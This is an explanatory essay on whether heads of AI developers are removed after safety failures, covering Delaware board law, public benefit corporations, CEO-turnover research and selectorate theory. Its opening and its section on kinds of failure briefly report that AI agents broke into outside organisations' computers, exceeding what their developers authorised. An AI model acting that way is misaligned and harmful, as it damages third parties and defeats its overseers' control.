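# Whether leaders of AI companies lose their posts after safety failures

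## Who appoints and removes the head of an AI company

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without a person directing each step, had broken into the computers of outside organisations. The section on how often leaders lose their posts after a safety failure covers what happened to the people who ran those developers. A safety failure is an event in which an AI developer's system, or its handling of that system, causes serious harm or breaches limits the developer had set. A leader's replacement risk is the probability of removal from office in a given period or after a given event. That risk depends first on who has the power to remove a chief executive, and company law gives that power to fewer people than one might expect.

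### The chain of appointment

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, who appoints everyone below, directly or through other managers. Those who elect or appoint someone can also remove them. The board stands between the shareholders and the chief executive because their interests may differ, which economists call the agency problem. Virginia Tech's textbook chapter *Corporate Governance* explains that a chief executive may care most about pay and a secure job, while the owners want their shares to gain value over the long term.

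Many American AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law supplies the detailed rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. The chief executive and other officers hold their posts on terms that the bylaws prescribe or the board sets. Unless the company's own documents require more, a majority of the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five directors can meet and three of them can dismiss the chief executive. The meeting can be a conference call. The board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing, and a chief executive who also sits on the board is unlikely to do so.

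Shareholders generally can't fire a chief executive themselves. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) recounts a case in which stockholders of a private company tried to remove its chief executive by written consent, and a Delaware court held that only the board can hire and fire officers. Shareholders also can't give themselves that power in a bylaw. *Gorman v. Salamone*, by the law firm Hodgson Russ, describes a 2015 case in which the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, struck down such a bylaw because it would have kept directors from "discharging one of their most important functions". The company's charter, its founding document, can reserve the power for shareholders if it does so expressly.

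Shareholders can replace a chief executive by changing the board. Holders of a majority of the votes may remove any director, with or without cause, and elect others who will dismiss the chief executive. A company can slow this down with a staggered board, whose directors are divided into two or three classes, with only one class up for election each year. Shareholders can then remove a director early only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise, so with three equal classes a challenger needs two annual elections to win most of the seats. A charter may also let one class of shares elect certain directors, and only the holders of those shares can then remove them without cause. Special appointment rights can let a body other than the ordinary investors choose directors. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's operating company, and a trust can elect most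 of Anthropic's directors. The section on voting control describes both arrangements.

Directors cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), in which the Court of Chancery restated the rule and struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk the board. A founder whom the board dismisses as chief executive can therefore stay on as a director, and vote on the successor, until the term ends or shareholders remove the founder from the board.

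Voting against a chief executive also carries a personal risk. *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* presents a mathematical model in which each director receives a noisy private signal of the chief executive's ability, discusses it with the others and then votes. A chief executive who survives the vote can punish the directors who voted for dismissal. A director with doubts therefore has some reason to keep quiet until enough colleagues share them.

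### Whose interests the board serves

A director is a fiduciary, which Lumen Learning defines as "a person to whom power is entrusted for another's benefit". Broadly, directors must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and put the company's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). Courts have derived an oversight duty from these, which requires directors to monitor the company's central risks. This duty is relevant to the view that the threat must come from regulators and courts.

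Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may weigh the interests of staff, customers or the public only so far as this advances shareholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Such a board can dismiss a chief executive over safety, but its reasons must relate to those financial interests, such as the cost of lawsuits or lost customers.

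A public benefit corporation works differently, at least on paper. It is a for-profit company whose charter names one or more public benefits. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by its conduct, and the stated benefit. Delaware created the form in 2013. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that trade on public markets or plan to, and lists artificial intelligence among the industries where the form is now common. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company use it.

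The balancing duty is hard to enforce. Directors owe the public no duty based on the company's stated benefit, so someone harmed by an AI system cannot sue them for neglecting it. Only shareholders can bring a claim, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, a 2% stake is worth $10 billion. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its governing documents require it.

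A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of directors of public benefit corporations in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a lender to international students that was running out of cash. Two existing lenders offered a rescue loan that could raise their holding from about 25% of the shares to about 85%, and other shareholders sued the directors who had approved it. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, a rule known as *Revlon*. The judge held that *Revlon* cannot apply to directors who are required by statute to balance three interests, and he dismissed the claims. As Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, he relied on a safe harbour in the statute, which protects a decision that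 is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

MPower's dispute was about a loan, and a court might treat a dismissal differently. If the same reasoning applies, directors could remove a leader because the company's systems endanger the public, even if that leader is making shareholders rich. They could also keep that leader, provided they had informed themselves and had no personal stake in the decision.

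The other important form is the controlled company, a listed company in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Founders often gain that majority through super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. If a founder owns a tenth of the shares and each carries ten votes, while everyone else's carry one, the founder has 100 votes for every 90 held by all the other shareholders combined. A chief executive with a majority of the votes can usually remove the directors who might otherwise remove the chief executive. Stock-exchange rules normally require a majority of independent directors, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*, but the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both exempt controlled companies.

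### Pushed or jumped

Forced turnover means a chief executive's departure that the board or owners bring about, including resignations under pressure. It is hard to observe because companies need not disclose the true reason for a departure, and Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, point out that the board and the chief executive usually both want it to look voluntary. Investors' reactions are another reason to present it that way. John, in *Voluntary or Forced CEO Turnover?*, finds that companies whose insiders know much more than investors often report forced departures as voluntary, and that the market then reacts less badly. AI developers seem to be such companies, since they have unreleased models and confidential tests.

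Accounts of why someone left a post can differ even when nobody is hiding anything. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke left his post as OpenAI's head of safety, some way below the chief executive. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) presents this as a resignation, while Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, describes a reorganization that put one executive in charge of both research and safety.

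Researchers who need to classify thousands of departures as forced or voluntary mostly use a procedure that Robert Parrino published in 1997, described in exechange's *State of research*. A departure counts as forced if the *Wall Street Journal* reports that the chief executive was fired, was forced out or left over unspecified policy differences. Other departures count as forced if the chief executive is under 60 and the newspaper either gives no reason such as death, ill health or another post, or reports a retirement that the company announced less than six months ahead. The researcher then searches the wider press and reclassifies such a departure as voluntary if the person took a comparable job elsewhere or left for personal or business reasons unconnected with the company.

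The procedure's main weakness is its age cutoff. Fee and colleagues, quoted by exechange, object that it treats a 59-year-old who leaves as almost certainly forced out and a 60-year-old as almost certainly not. They also suspect that journalists are more likely to write "forced" when a company is doing badly, which would create a link in the data between poor results and dismissal. Most heads of AI developers are well under 60, so the procedure would by default classify an abrupt, unexplained exit by one of them as forced.

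Exechange sells a "push-out score" from 0 to 10, based on signs such as short notice, a weak share price and lukewarm praise from the board. A Stanford team applied the score to 1,399 departures. According to Board Agenda's *Most CEO resignations may be terminations* (2022), 29% scored 8 or more, which suggests that the board forced the chief executive out, and 23% scored 2 or less. The other 48% fell in between, probably because the reason for a departure is often unclear. *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) provides an open record of the reasons for each departure, so readers can check the coding case by case.

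Jenter and Lewellen avoid the labels altogether. They ask how many departures would not have happened if the company had performed well. Chief executives of the best-performing companies also leave, through age or illness for example, and the rate at which they do so serves as an estimate of departures unrelated to performance. Any extra departures at worse-performing companies count as performance-induced:

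P(induced) = [P(all) − P(other)] / [1 − P(other)]

Here P(all) is the yearly chance that a chief executive at a given level of performance leaves for any reason, and P(other) is that chance at the top level of performance. Dividing by 1 − P(other) adjusts for those who would have left that year anyway. In one version of the estimates, the chance of leaving is 18.7% in the worst-performing tenth of companies and 7.7% in the best. Dividing the 11-point difference by 0.923 gives about a 12% chance of a performance-induced departure in the worst tenth. Across all companies, an estimated 38% of departures are performance-induced by this method, and 55% by a second method. Typical earlier studies classed only 13% to 21% of departures as forced.

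So boards, or at least bad results, may end far more careers than the official reasons suggest. The method won't transfer directly to safety, because it needs thousands of observations and AI developers have had few serious failures. It also measures only departures induced by poor performance, which would exclude a chief executive whose board dismissed them over a dangerous system while the share price was soaring.

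### What kind of failure

How much a board blames the company's leader for a safety failure depends partly on the kind of failure. The most familiar kind is harm to users, such as when a chatbot encourages someone to injure himself or gives bad medical advice. Directors can ask what the company knew when it released the product, as they would with any faulty product. A newer kind is loss of control of an agent, as in the 2026 break-ins, where the system exceeds what its developer authorised. Directors may struggle to tell whether the developer was careless or nobody could have foreseen the failure. When an outsider misuses a model, such as a criminal who uses it to write malicious software, the leader can blame the outsider, and the argument is about whether the safeguards were good enough.

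Concealing any of these is probably the worst for a leader, because directors get their information from the company's officers. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, but they can hardly keep relying on a chief executive's reports once they learn that those reports were false. A single event may fall under two headings. If a company conceals an agent's break-in for three months, its board might forgive the break-in but still dismiss the chief executive for concealing it.

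A departure over personal misconduct differs from one over a safety failure, even when the company is central to AI. Jensen Huang, who co-founded the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after press reports about his personal relationships. No AI system had harmed anyone or escaped control, so his exit is not evidence of how boards treat safety failures. Turnover data can fail to separate the two. Johan Maharjan's variant of Parrino's procedure counts any departure triggered by a scandal, probe or class action as forced, which could cover an affair as well as a dangerous product. Departures over poor financial results are even harder to distinguish, since a safety failure can cause those results. The useful test is whether the board would have acted if the failure had cost the company nothing.

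### Pressure without a vote

Huang's case shows that people with no vote on the board can put pressure on it. The directors accepted his resignation on 11 November. On 17 November the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on television that they would not reinstate him, but on 22 November they did, unanimously. Observer's *Why Nvidia's Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026) reports that an open letter in his support had drawn more than 200,000 signatures, about 10,000 of them from people whom the organisers identified as Nvidia employees. President Trump said he believed that his own intervention had mattered. The board said that it had met Huang and was satisfied with his candour, and that information from government officials had convinced it his return posed no national security risk. Associated Press' *Nvidia board unanimously reinstates Jensen Huang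 as CEO* (2026) quotes a statement in which the board's chairman said the decision served "our stockholders, employees, partners and customers". It is hard to tell from outside which of these pressures influenced the board most.

Several groups can put pressure on an AI developer. Staff can threaten to leave, and a rival will usually hire them. Suppliers of computing power can withhold capacity that a developer needs to train its next model, and a large customer can take its business elsewhere. Governments both regulate AI systems and buy them. Lenders can also turn their pressure into formal rights. Cooley reports that in the MPower rescue, the two lenders obtained the right to name seven directors, a majority of the board, and a veto over the hiring and firing of management.

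There are four views of what decides whether a leader keeps their post after a safety failure. The first is that directors learn from the failure that the chief executive is not up to the job, and appoint a successor if the change would be worth the disruption. The second, from political science, is that leaders stay as long as a small group of key supporters does better under them than under a rival, whatever happens to everyone else. The third is that voting control decides, so a leader who commands most of the votes for directors is safe however badly things go. The fourth is that boards, supporters and owners all have too little reason to act on safety, so the threat to a leader's position must come from regulators and courts.

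## The view that boards replace leaders who fail on safety

Economists who hold this view treat a dismissal as a decision about future performance. A board can't directly observe its chief executive's ability, so it starts with an estimate and revises it in light of events. It dismisses the chief executive when it expects a successor to do enough better to justify the change. Hermalin and Weisbach, who did much to develop this approach, argue in *Understanding Corporate Governance Through Learning Models of Managerial Competence* that research on companies has concentrated on controlling what managers do. It has paid less attention to what employers infer about managers' ability, although managers care a good deal about those inferences.

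Applied to safety, the view is attractive mainly because it doesn't require anyone on the board to care about the public. Directors who think only of the company's value will still remove a leader who seems likely to cause another expensive accident. They don't have to prove that the leader did anything wrong, only conclude that somebody else would probably do better.

### What a board learns from one incident

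Suppose that directors think their chief executive is careful with probability 0.8. The company has a 5% chance of a serious incident each year under a careful leader and a 20% chance under a careless one. (The figures are purely illustrative.) Then an incident happens. Out of 1,000 companies in this position, 800 have careful leaders, and 40 of those companies have an incident. The other 200 have careless leaders, and 40 of those have an incident too. Half of the companies with an incident therefore have a careful leader, so the directors should lower their estimate from 0.8 to 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

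P(careful | incident) = (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 0.5

Suppose also that a careless leader costs the company 10 units more than a careful one, and that a successor would be careful with probability 0.8. Keeping the present leader has an expected cost of 0.5 × 10 = 5 units, and appointing a successor has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2 units. Replacing the leader saves 3 units, so the board should do it only if severance pay, disruption and lost staff would cost less than 3 units.

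The damage from the incident itself isn't part of this calculation, because replacing the leader would not undo it. A near miss can therefore count as heavily against a leader as a disaster, if careless leaders have four times as many near misses as careful ones.

A good safety record protects a leader, but less than one might expect. Five years without an incident would raise the board's estimate of the probability that the leader is careful from 0.8 to about 0.90. One incident would then lower it to 0.70, and the gain from replacing the leader would be only about 1 unit. Commercial talent also protects a leader. If the leader is worth 4 units more to the company than any available successor for reasons unrelated to safety, the board will keep the leader even if it thinks carelessness is as likely as care.

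The 10 units are also the company's own losses, so harm to outsiders counts only if it costs the company money or if the directors of a public benefit corporation choose to include it.

The example leaves out that the board can dismiss the successor too, which is a reason in favour of dismissal. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, describe a model in which this option makes a little-known outsider more attractive than a familiar insider, other things being equal. If the outsider does well, the company keeps the benefit, and if not, the board can replace them. But this works only if the directors watch the new leader closely enough to judge how well they are doing.

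### When every developer has incidents

Incidents might be common even under careful leaders if every developer's agents sometimes escaped its control. Suppose the yearly chance of an incident were 40% under a careful leader and 50% under a careless one. Of the 1,000 companies, 320 with careful leaders and 100 with careless leaders would have an incident. The probability that a leader is careful, given an incident, would be 320/420, or about 0.76, only slightly below the 0.80 before the incident. The gain from replacing the leader would fall to about 0.4 units, and almost any loss from dismissing the leader would outweigh it.

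How far an incident lowers the directors' estimate depends on the ratio between the two rates. An incident is four times as likely under a careless leader in the first case, but only 1.25 times as likely in the second. A single incident lowered the estimate to about 0.5 in the first case, but at the higher rates in the second, it would take an incident every year for six years. A board therefore learns little about its leader from an incident that all its rivals have also had.

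Comparison with rivals is the natural standard for judging a leader. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu, in *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover*, expect boards to make better dismissal decisions in industries whose companies are similar, because directors there have a benchmark. They cite Parrino's 1997 study, which found that forced turnover was more common in such industries. Leading AI developers are similar in that they build similar systems and hire from the same pool of researchers. But there are only a few of them, and a board learns about incidents elsewhere mainly from what rivals disclose. A developer that looks hard for incidents and reports them all may seem worse run than one that doesn't look.

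Another, more basic weakness of the comparison as a standard for safety is that each board can make a sensible decision about its own chief executive while the industry as a whole remains reckless. If every developer has at least a 40% chance of a serious incident each year, the public is in considerable danger, but no board has much reason to replace its leader, because the successor would come from the same pool and run nearly the same risk.

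Real directors may not follow Bayes' rule. Hermalin (2017), in *Biased Monitors*, considers directors who commit the base-rate fallacy, judging by the latest evidence and neglecting what they knew before. In the example, directors who forgot their initial 0.8 would consider only that incidents are more common under careless leaders. After one incident, they would put the probability of a careful leader at 0.2 with the lower rates and at only 0.44 even with the higher rates. With the higher rates, they would expect to gain about 3.6 units by dismissing someone whose record was much like everyone else's. Hermalin finds that this bias can either hurt or benefit companies.

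### Successful leaders and friendlier boards

This section has so far treated the board as a neutral judge. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, examine how directors are chosen. In their model, the company first performs well or badly under its chief executive, and the directors revise their estimate of the leader's ability. They then either appoint someone else or bargain with the leader over pay and over who will fill vacancies on the board. Next, the board decides whether to spend resources on a second, closer assessment of the chief executive's ability, which more independent boards are more inclined to do. The board then keeps or dismisses the chief executive, and the company's final profits depend on the ability of whoever is in charge.

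A chief executive who enjoys the job would rather avoid the second look, because it can only increase the risk of dismissal. One who seems much more able than any likely successor can bargain for more money or friendlier directors. The board agrees more readily to friendlier directors. Its members regard their present independence as about right, so they lose almost nothing by giving up a little of it, while every extra dollar of pay costs a full dollar. Leaders who perform well therefore end up with less independent boards, and those who perform badly risk dismissal.

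The paper is theoretical and offers no estimates, but others have tested its predictions. Graham, Kim and Leary (2017), in *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, find that board independence at American companies from 1918 to 2011 rose significantly in the year a new chief executive arrived and declined with each further year in office. Adams and colleagues report that other studies mostly support the predictions. The one exception they report is Baker and Gompers, who found slightly more outside directors under long-serving chief executives, though the relationship was not statistically significant. Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, estimates a similar model and finds that most of the surplus being bargained over goes into the chief executive's pay. Money may therefore matter more in these bargains than Hermalin and Weisbach's argument implies.

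Their model has only one kind of ability, which is a problem for safety. A leader who has multiplied the company's value will get lighter supervision of everything, including the testing of dangerous systems. The boom in AI may have a similar effect. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Song and Thakor in which boards are tougher on chief executives' projects in a downturn and more lenient in an upturn, when good projects are plentiful. If both arguments hold, supervision will be weakest at the fastest-growing developers.

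### The cost of a dismissal

Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, estimates the cost of dismissal, which the worked example left open. In his model, boards learn about a chief executive's ability over time and incur a cost when they replace one. He calculates how large that cost must be to explain how rarely boards fire anyone. According to Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired?* (2011), the 500 largest companies forced out about 2% of their chief executives a year between 1970 and 2006, whereas the model predicts about 13% if directors bear no personal costs. Taylor finds that, to match the observed rate, the average board must behave as if a replacement costs shareholders at least $200 million.

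Most of the estimated cost of firing a CEO isn't a real cost to shareholders. Taylor separates direct costs, such as severance pay, from entrenchment, the costs that directors feel and shareholders don't, such as losing a friend or endangering their own seats. The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) puts the direct cost at about $300 million per firing and the entrenchment cost at about $1 billion. Both figures exceed the $200 million in Taylor's summary, which is a minimum. His model implies that removing entrenchment would raise shareholder value by 3%, all else being equal.

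In those proportions, directors act as if a dismissal costs more than four times what it does. If firing the leader in the worked example cost 1 unit, they would treat it as costing over 4, so they would keep a leader whose removal was worth 3.

Taylor's estimate warrants some caution because he infers the cost from the rarity of dismissals, so anything else that makes dismissals look rare will inflate it. Fortune quotes him as saying that his definition probably undercounts forced departures, and if so, directors are less reluctant than the model implies. He also points out that shareholders may accept some entrenchment in advance, for instance by appointing a friendly board, to attract a talented chief executive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement* (2019) instead describes a model in which a board dismisses a chief executive too often because it would have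 to pay too much to learn what the chief executive knows. The article also cites Taylor's finding that boards of large companies fire more often than is best for shareholders, although that result was not statistically significant.

Directors can lose shareholders' support even when they succeed in dismissing a chief executive. Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025) reports on research into directors involved in a chief executive's forced departure. Shareholders withheld nearly 20% more votes from them on average at later elections, and the effect lasted three years. Shareholders punished directors only when they could blame the board for the departure, for example because it had monitored the chief executive badly or had only reacted to events. They could easily blame the board for a dismissal after a safety failure, since they might ask why the directors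 had noticed nothing earlier. Such votes matter less, however, where a trust or foundation chooses the directors.

### Directors who keep their doubts to themselves

Taylor treats the board as a single decision-maker, whereas a 2012 working paper by Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu models each director separately. In their model, directors whose private signals about the chief executive are bad may still keep quiet, for fear of what the chief executive might do after surviving a vote. But directors who help to keep a bad chief executive also lose money, because their own shares are worth less.

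A director with a bad signal will speak and vote honestly only if the following holds:

(ρ × c) / q ≤ P(majority) × [P(bad leader) − P(bad successor)] / [1 − P(majority)]

Here c is the loss from failed dissent, ρ is the chance that the chief executive learns who spoke against them, and q is what the director loses under a bad leader. P(majority) is the chance that most directors have received bad signals, as estimated by a director who has received one.

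Suppose a board has nine directors, the initial probability that the leader or any successor is careful is 0.8, and each director's signal is right 80% of the time. A director with a bad signal then thinks the leader is equally likely to be careful or careless. The chance that at least four of the other eight also have bad signals is about 0.52. The right-hand side is therefore 0.52 × (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.48, or about 0.33. So the director will speak up only if the expected penalty for dissent is at most a third of the personal harm that director would suffer from a careless leader. If the penalty is higher, every director praises the leader and votes to keep them, even if all nine privately believe the leader is careless.

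Public news affects how risky it is for a director to oppose the chief executive. A publicly known incident makes dissent safer, because each director knows that the others have heard about it and may share the same doubts. Good news makes dissent riskier, even when the news has nothing to do with safety. A director who privately thinks the company is heading for an accident, but sees excellent results, will expect colleagues to side with the chief executive.

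Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu also extend the model to two votes, with clear public evidence arriving in between. Directors who have a lot to fear from failed dissent never fire anyone at the first vote, but wait for the evidence even though waiting costs them money. Waiting may be tolerable when the evidence is a falling share price, but the evidence that an AI system is dangerous may be an accident. The model is therefore much better at explaining dismissals after a disaster than dismissals that might prevent one.

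Some boards do act early. The paper cites a 2011 study by Ertugrul and Krishnan, who found that directors of such boards own more shares and take more of their pay in shares. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu therefore suggest paying directors more in shares, or guaranteeing their seats for a period so that they can dissent safely. The guarantee would suit an AI developer well enough, but paying directors in shares is more doubtful, because a director with a large holding also has a reason to want products released quickly. Yet a director with no shares loses little under a bad leader except reputation, so a developer that keeps its directors free of financial interests may also give them less reason to risk speaking up.

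### Can directors find out what happened?

The main objection to this approach is that directors depend on the leader for information, and often for their seats. The worked example assumed they hear of every incident. Suppose instead that careful leaders report every incident and careless ones conceal half. At the original incident rates, directors would hear of an incident in 5% of years under a careful leader and 10% under a careless one. A reported incident would lower their estimate only to 0.67, and the gain from replacement would fall from 3 units to 1.3. If careless leaders concealed three-quarters of their incidents, the two reported rates would be equal and directors would learn nothing from a report.

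Adams and colleagues doubt that a board can detect wrongdoing by managers directly, and think that at best it relies on outside auditors, regulators and sometimes the press. Many directors don't seem to see this as their job. In a survey by Demb and Neubauer, mostly of directors outside the United States, 75% said they set strategy or overall direction, but only 45% said they oversaw top management and 26% said they hired and fired it. A chief executive who influences nominations can also fill the board with allies. This is central to the view that leaders stay while their key supporters stay.

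Defenders of the learning view reply that independent directors behave differently. Weisbach found in 1988 that poor performance was more likely to lead to a chief executive's departure when outsiders dominated the board. Dahya and colleagues found something similar among British companies that adopted the Cadbury Commission's recommendations on governance. These studies, which Adams and colleagues summarise, measure financial performance, so they only indirectly support the claim that independent directors would act on safety.

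Independence can also make directors less well informed. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Adams and Ferreira in which a chief executive shares information with a friendly board to get its advice, but withholds it from a board so independent that it would probably use the information to take over decisions. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu conclude that the best board often includes both managers and outsiders, because managers know more but have more to fear from the chief executive.

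An outside inquiry avoids some of this difficulty, because investigators can question staff and read records without going through the chief executive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) describes a model in which boards are less friendly to the chief executive when information is easier to get. An inquiry can also help distinguish careful leaders from careless ones when the incident itself can't. In the earlier case, every developer has incidents, at rates of 40% under careful leaders and 50% under careless ones. If investigators find ignored warnings behind 10% of incidents under careful leaders and 60% under careless ones, then finding such warnings lowers the probability that the leader is careful from 0.76 to 0.35 and raises the gain from replacement from 0.4 to 4.5 units.

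A written report also helps directors coordinate, because each knows that the others have read the same findings. But the board usually has to order the inquiry itself unless a regulator or court steps in. A director who proposes one reveals doubts about the chief executive before there is a report, and may suffer for it if the rest of the board refuses.

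## The view that leaders stay while their key supporters stay

In the learning view, directors judge how good their leader is. They may also consider what they themselves would lose if the leader left, and selectorate theory starts from this concern. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed it to explain why some rulers keep power after failures that make others lose it. The theory is about countries, but two of the four have also applied it to companies.

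### The selectorate and the winning coalition

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by two numbers. S is the size of the selectorate, everyone who has a say in choosing the leader. W is the size of the winning coalition, the smallest group within the selectorate whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and W depends on the electoral rules. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be the party's members, and the winning coalition may be a few powerful officials.

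The leader can spend a budget on two kinds of benefit. Private benefits, such as monopolies, posts and bribes, go only to the leader's supporters. Public benefits, such as the rule of law or national defence, reach everyone. Suppose $1,000 would buy a public benefit worth $20 to each person. A leader with 10 supporters could instead give each of them $100, which they would prefer. With 100 supporters, each would get only $10, so they would prefer the public benefit. The two options are worth the same to each supporter when there are 50 of them. A leader with enough supporters will therefore provide public benefits even without caring about the public.

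A challenger can always promise the leader's supporters more than they get now, but they can't rely on the promise. Once in office, the challenger will find out which people in the selectorate suit him best and build a lasting coalition from them, which may not include the supporters who put him there. In the model, everyone in the selectorate is equally likely to be chosen, so a supporter who defects has a W/S chance of keeping the private benefits. The present leader has already chosen the supporters she prefers and can credibly promise to keep giving them those benefits. When W/S is low, a supporter who defects will probably lose the private benefits, so supporters stay loyal even to a leader who gives them less than the challenger offers.

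Formally, a supporter stays if

v(m) / (1 − δ) ≥ v(R) + [δ / (1 − δ)] × [(W/S) × v(m) + (1 − W/S) × u(m)]

The left-hand side is the value to a supporter of staying with a leader who spends m in every period. v(m) is what a supporter gets from that spending, u(m) is the public part alone, and δ is the weight that supporters give to the next period compared with the present one. The right-hand side is the value of joining a challenger, who spends the whole budget R at once to win supporters over. After that he spends only m, and the supporter has a W/S chance of sharing in the private part.

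The condition is easier to read if all benefits are private and supporters value every unit equally. The least that the leader must spend to keep the coalition is then

m = R × (1 − δ) / (1 − δ × W/S)

With S = 100 and δ = 0.9, the leader needs to spend 11% of the budget if W is 10 and 18% if W is 50. If supporters are less patient, with δ = 0.5, the figures rise to 53% and 67%. Patient supporters help the leader because they care more about future payments, which only the present leader can guarantee.

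Whatever the leader doesn't spend on supporters is a reserve. In the formal model the leader always survives, so the model alone can't tell us which failures end a career. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a larger reserve makes a crisis easier to survive, since the leader can use it to compensate supporters for what they have lost. Leaders with a small coalition and a large selectorate have the largest reserves. (The effects of W and S reverse when W is more than about half of S, because the leader then only has to stop the challenger from gathering enough people.)

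### What a failure costs a supporter

A one-period example shows how coalition size matters after a failure. It is much simpler than the model and leaves out the challenger's opening offer. A leader shares 100 units equally among W supporters drawn from a selectorate of 100, and a successor would do the same with a randomly chosen coalition.

If W is 10, each supporter gets 10 units. After a change of leader, each would have a 10% chance of getting 10 units, or 1 unit on average, so supporters who defect lose an average of 9 units. If W is 50, each supporter gets 2 units and would have a 50% chance of getting 2 units after a change. That is also 1 unit on average, so supporters who defect lose an average of only 1 unit.

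Now suppose the leader's failure deprives everyone of a public benefit worth 3 units, which a new leader would restore. Members of the large coalition would lose 1 unit and gain 3 by defecting, so they defect, while members of the small coalition would lose 9 and gain 3, so they stay. With these figures, any coalition of more than 25 people would abandon the leader.

Restoring the benefit would give the selectorate as a whole 300 units, while the 100 private units would only change hands. The leader of the small coalition still survives, because its ten members would each lose 9 units if the leader were replaced.

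The supporters in the example could keep the leader even if all ten knew that the failure was the leader's fault and that a successor would be more careful. In this view, an outside inquiry makes a difference only if it changes what the supporters expect to receive, whereas in the learning view it can end a leader's career by revealing carelessness.

The small coalition will abandon the leader if the failure damages its private benefits. If the failure permanently cut the budget from 100 units to 30, each of the ten supporters would get 3 units under the current leader and expect 0.3 after a change of leader. Defecting would cost each supporter 2.7 units, less than the 3 they would gain.

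Supporters may also leave if they doubt that the leader will be there to reward them. In *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) use the theory to derive and test five hypotheses about how chronic illness and coalition size together affect a leader's risk of losing power. A chief executive who faced prosecution after an accident might lose supporters for a similar reason.

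### Failed policies and natural disasters

*Policy Failure and Political Survival* (Bueno De Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) tested the theory on more than 2,700 leaders from all states between 1816 and 1990. A large winning coalition shortened a leader's time in office, and a large selectorate lengthened it. When policies failed, leaders with a large selectorate were more likely to stay in office than those with a large coalition.

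Natural disasters allow a more specific test, since no leader causes an earthquake but a government's preparations affect how many people it kills. Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, studied 1,111 leaders between 1961 and 2004. They scored the size of each country's winning coalition from 0 (typically a military regime) to 1 (which includes the democracies of Western Europe). Their disaster data cover any event that killed at least ten people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. They estimated separately how the number of disasters and the number of deaths affected a leader's risk of removal.

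In countries with the largest coalitions, five disasters in a year lowered a leader's risk of removal by about 7% if no one died, perhaps because the leader had a chance to look competent and hand out aid. If 10,000 people died, the risk nearly doubled. In countries with the smallest coalitions, five disasters raised the risk by about 20%, but the number of deaths hardly mattered.

The last result is what the theory predicts, because deaths among the general public do little harm to an autocrat's supporters. Quiroz Flores and Smith explain the 20% by protest. Disasters crowd angry people together in camps and can weaken the state's ability to suppress them, and each additional disaster raised the level of protest in autocracies by about 2%. After Cyclone Nargis in 2008, the Burmese army forcibly dispersed survivors from camps, schools and monasteries. So people outside the coalition can endanger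 a leader, but they do it by organising against the whole regime.

These results support the theory less firmly than they may seem to. A year with 10,000 deaths is very rare in a democracy (0.21% of cases), so the near-doubling depends heavily on the form of the statistical model. Some countries also report disasters more fully than others. The measure of coalition size is closely correlated with an ordinary measure of democracy, and Quiroz Flores and Smith get similar results when they use the democracy measure instead. It is therefore hard to tell whether leaders answer for deaths because of large coalitions or because of elections and a free press.

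The democratic results also fit the learning view. Ahlerup, an economist at the University of Gothenburg, argues that voters may plausibly take a disaster as a sign of an incompetent government. Voters who judge the government by a death toll would remove the leader, as members of a large coalition would. The results from autocracies are more informative, because a high death toll should be evidence of incompetence there too, yet it makes little difference to whether the leader stays.

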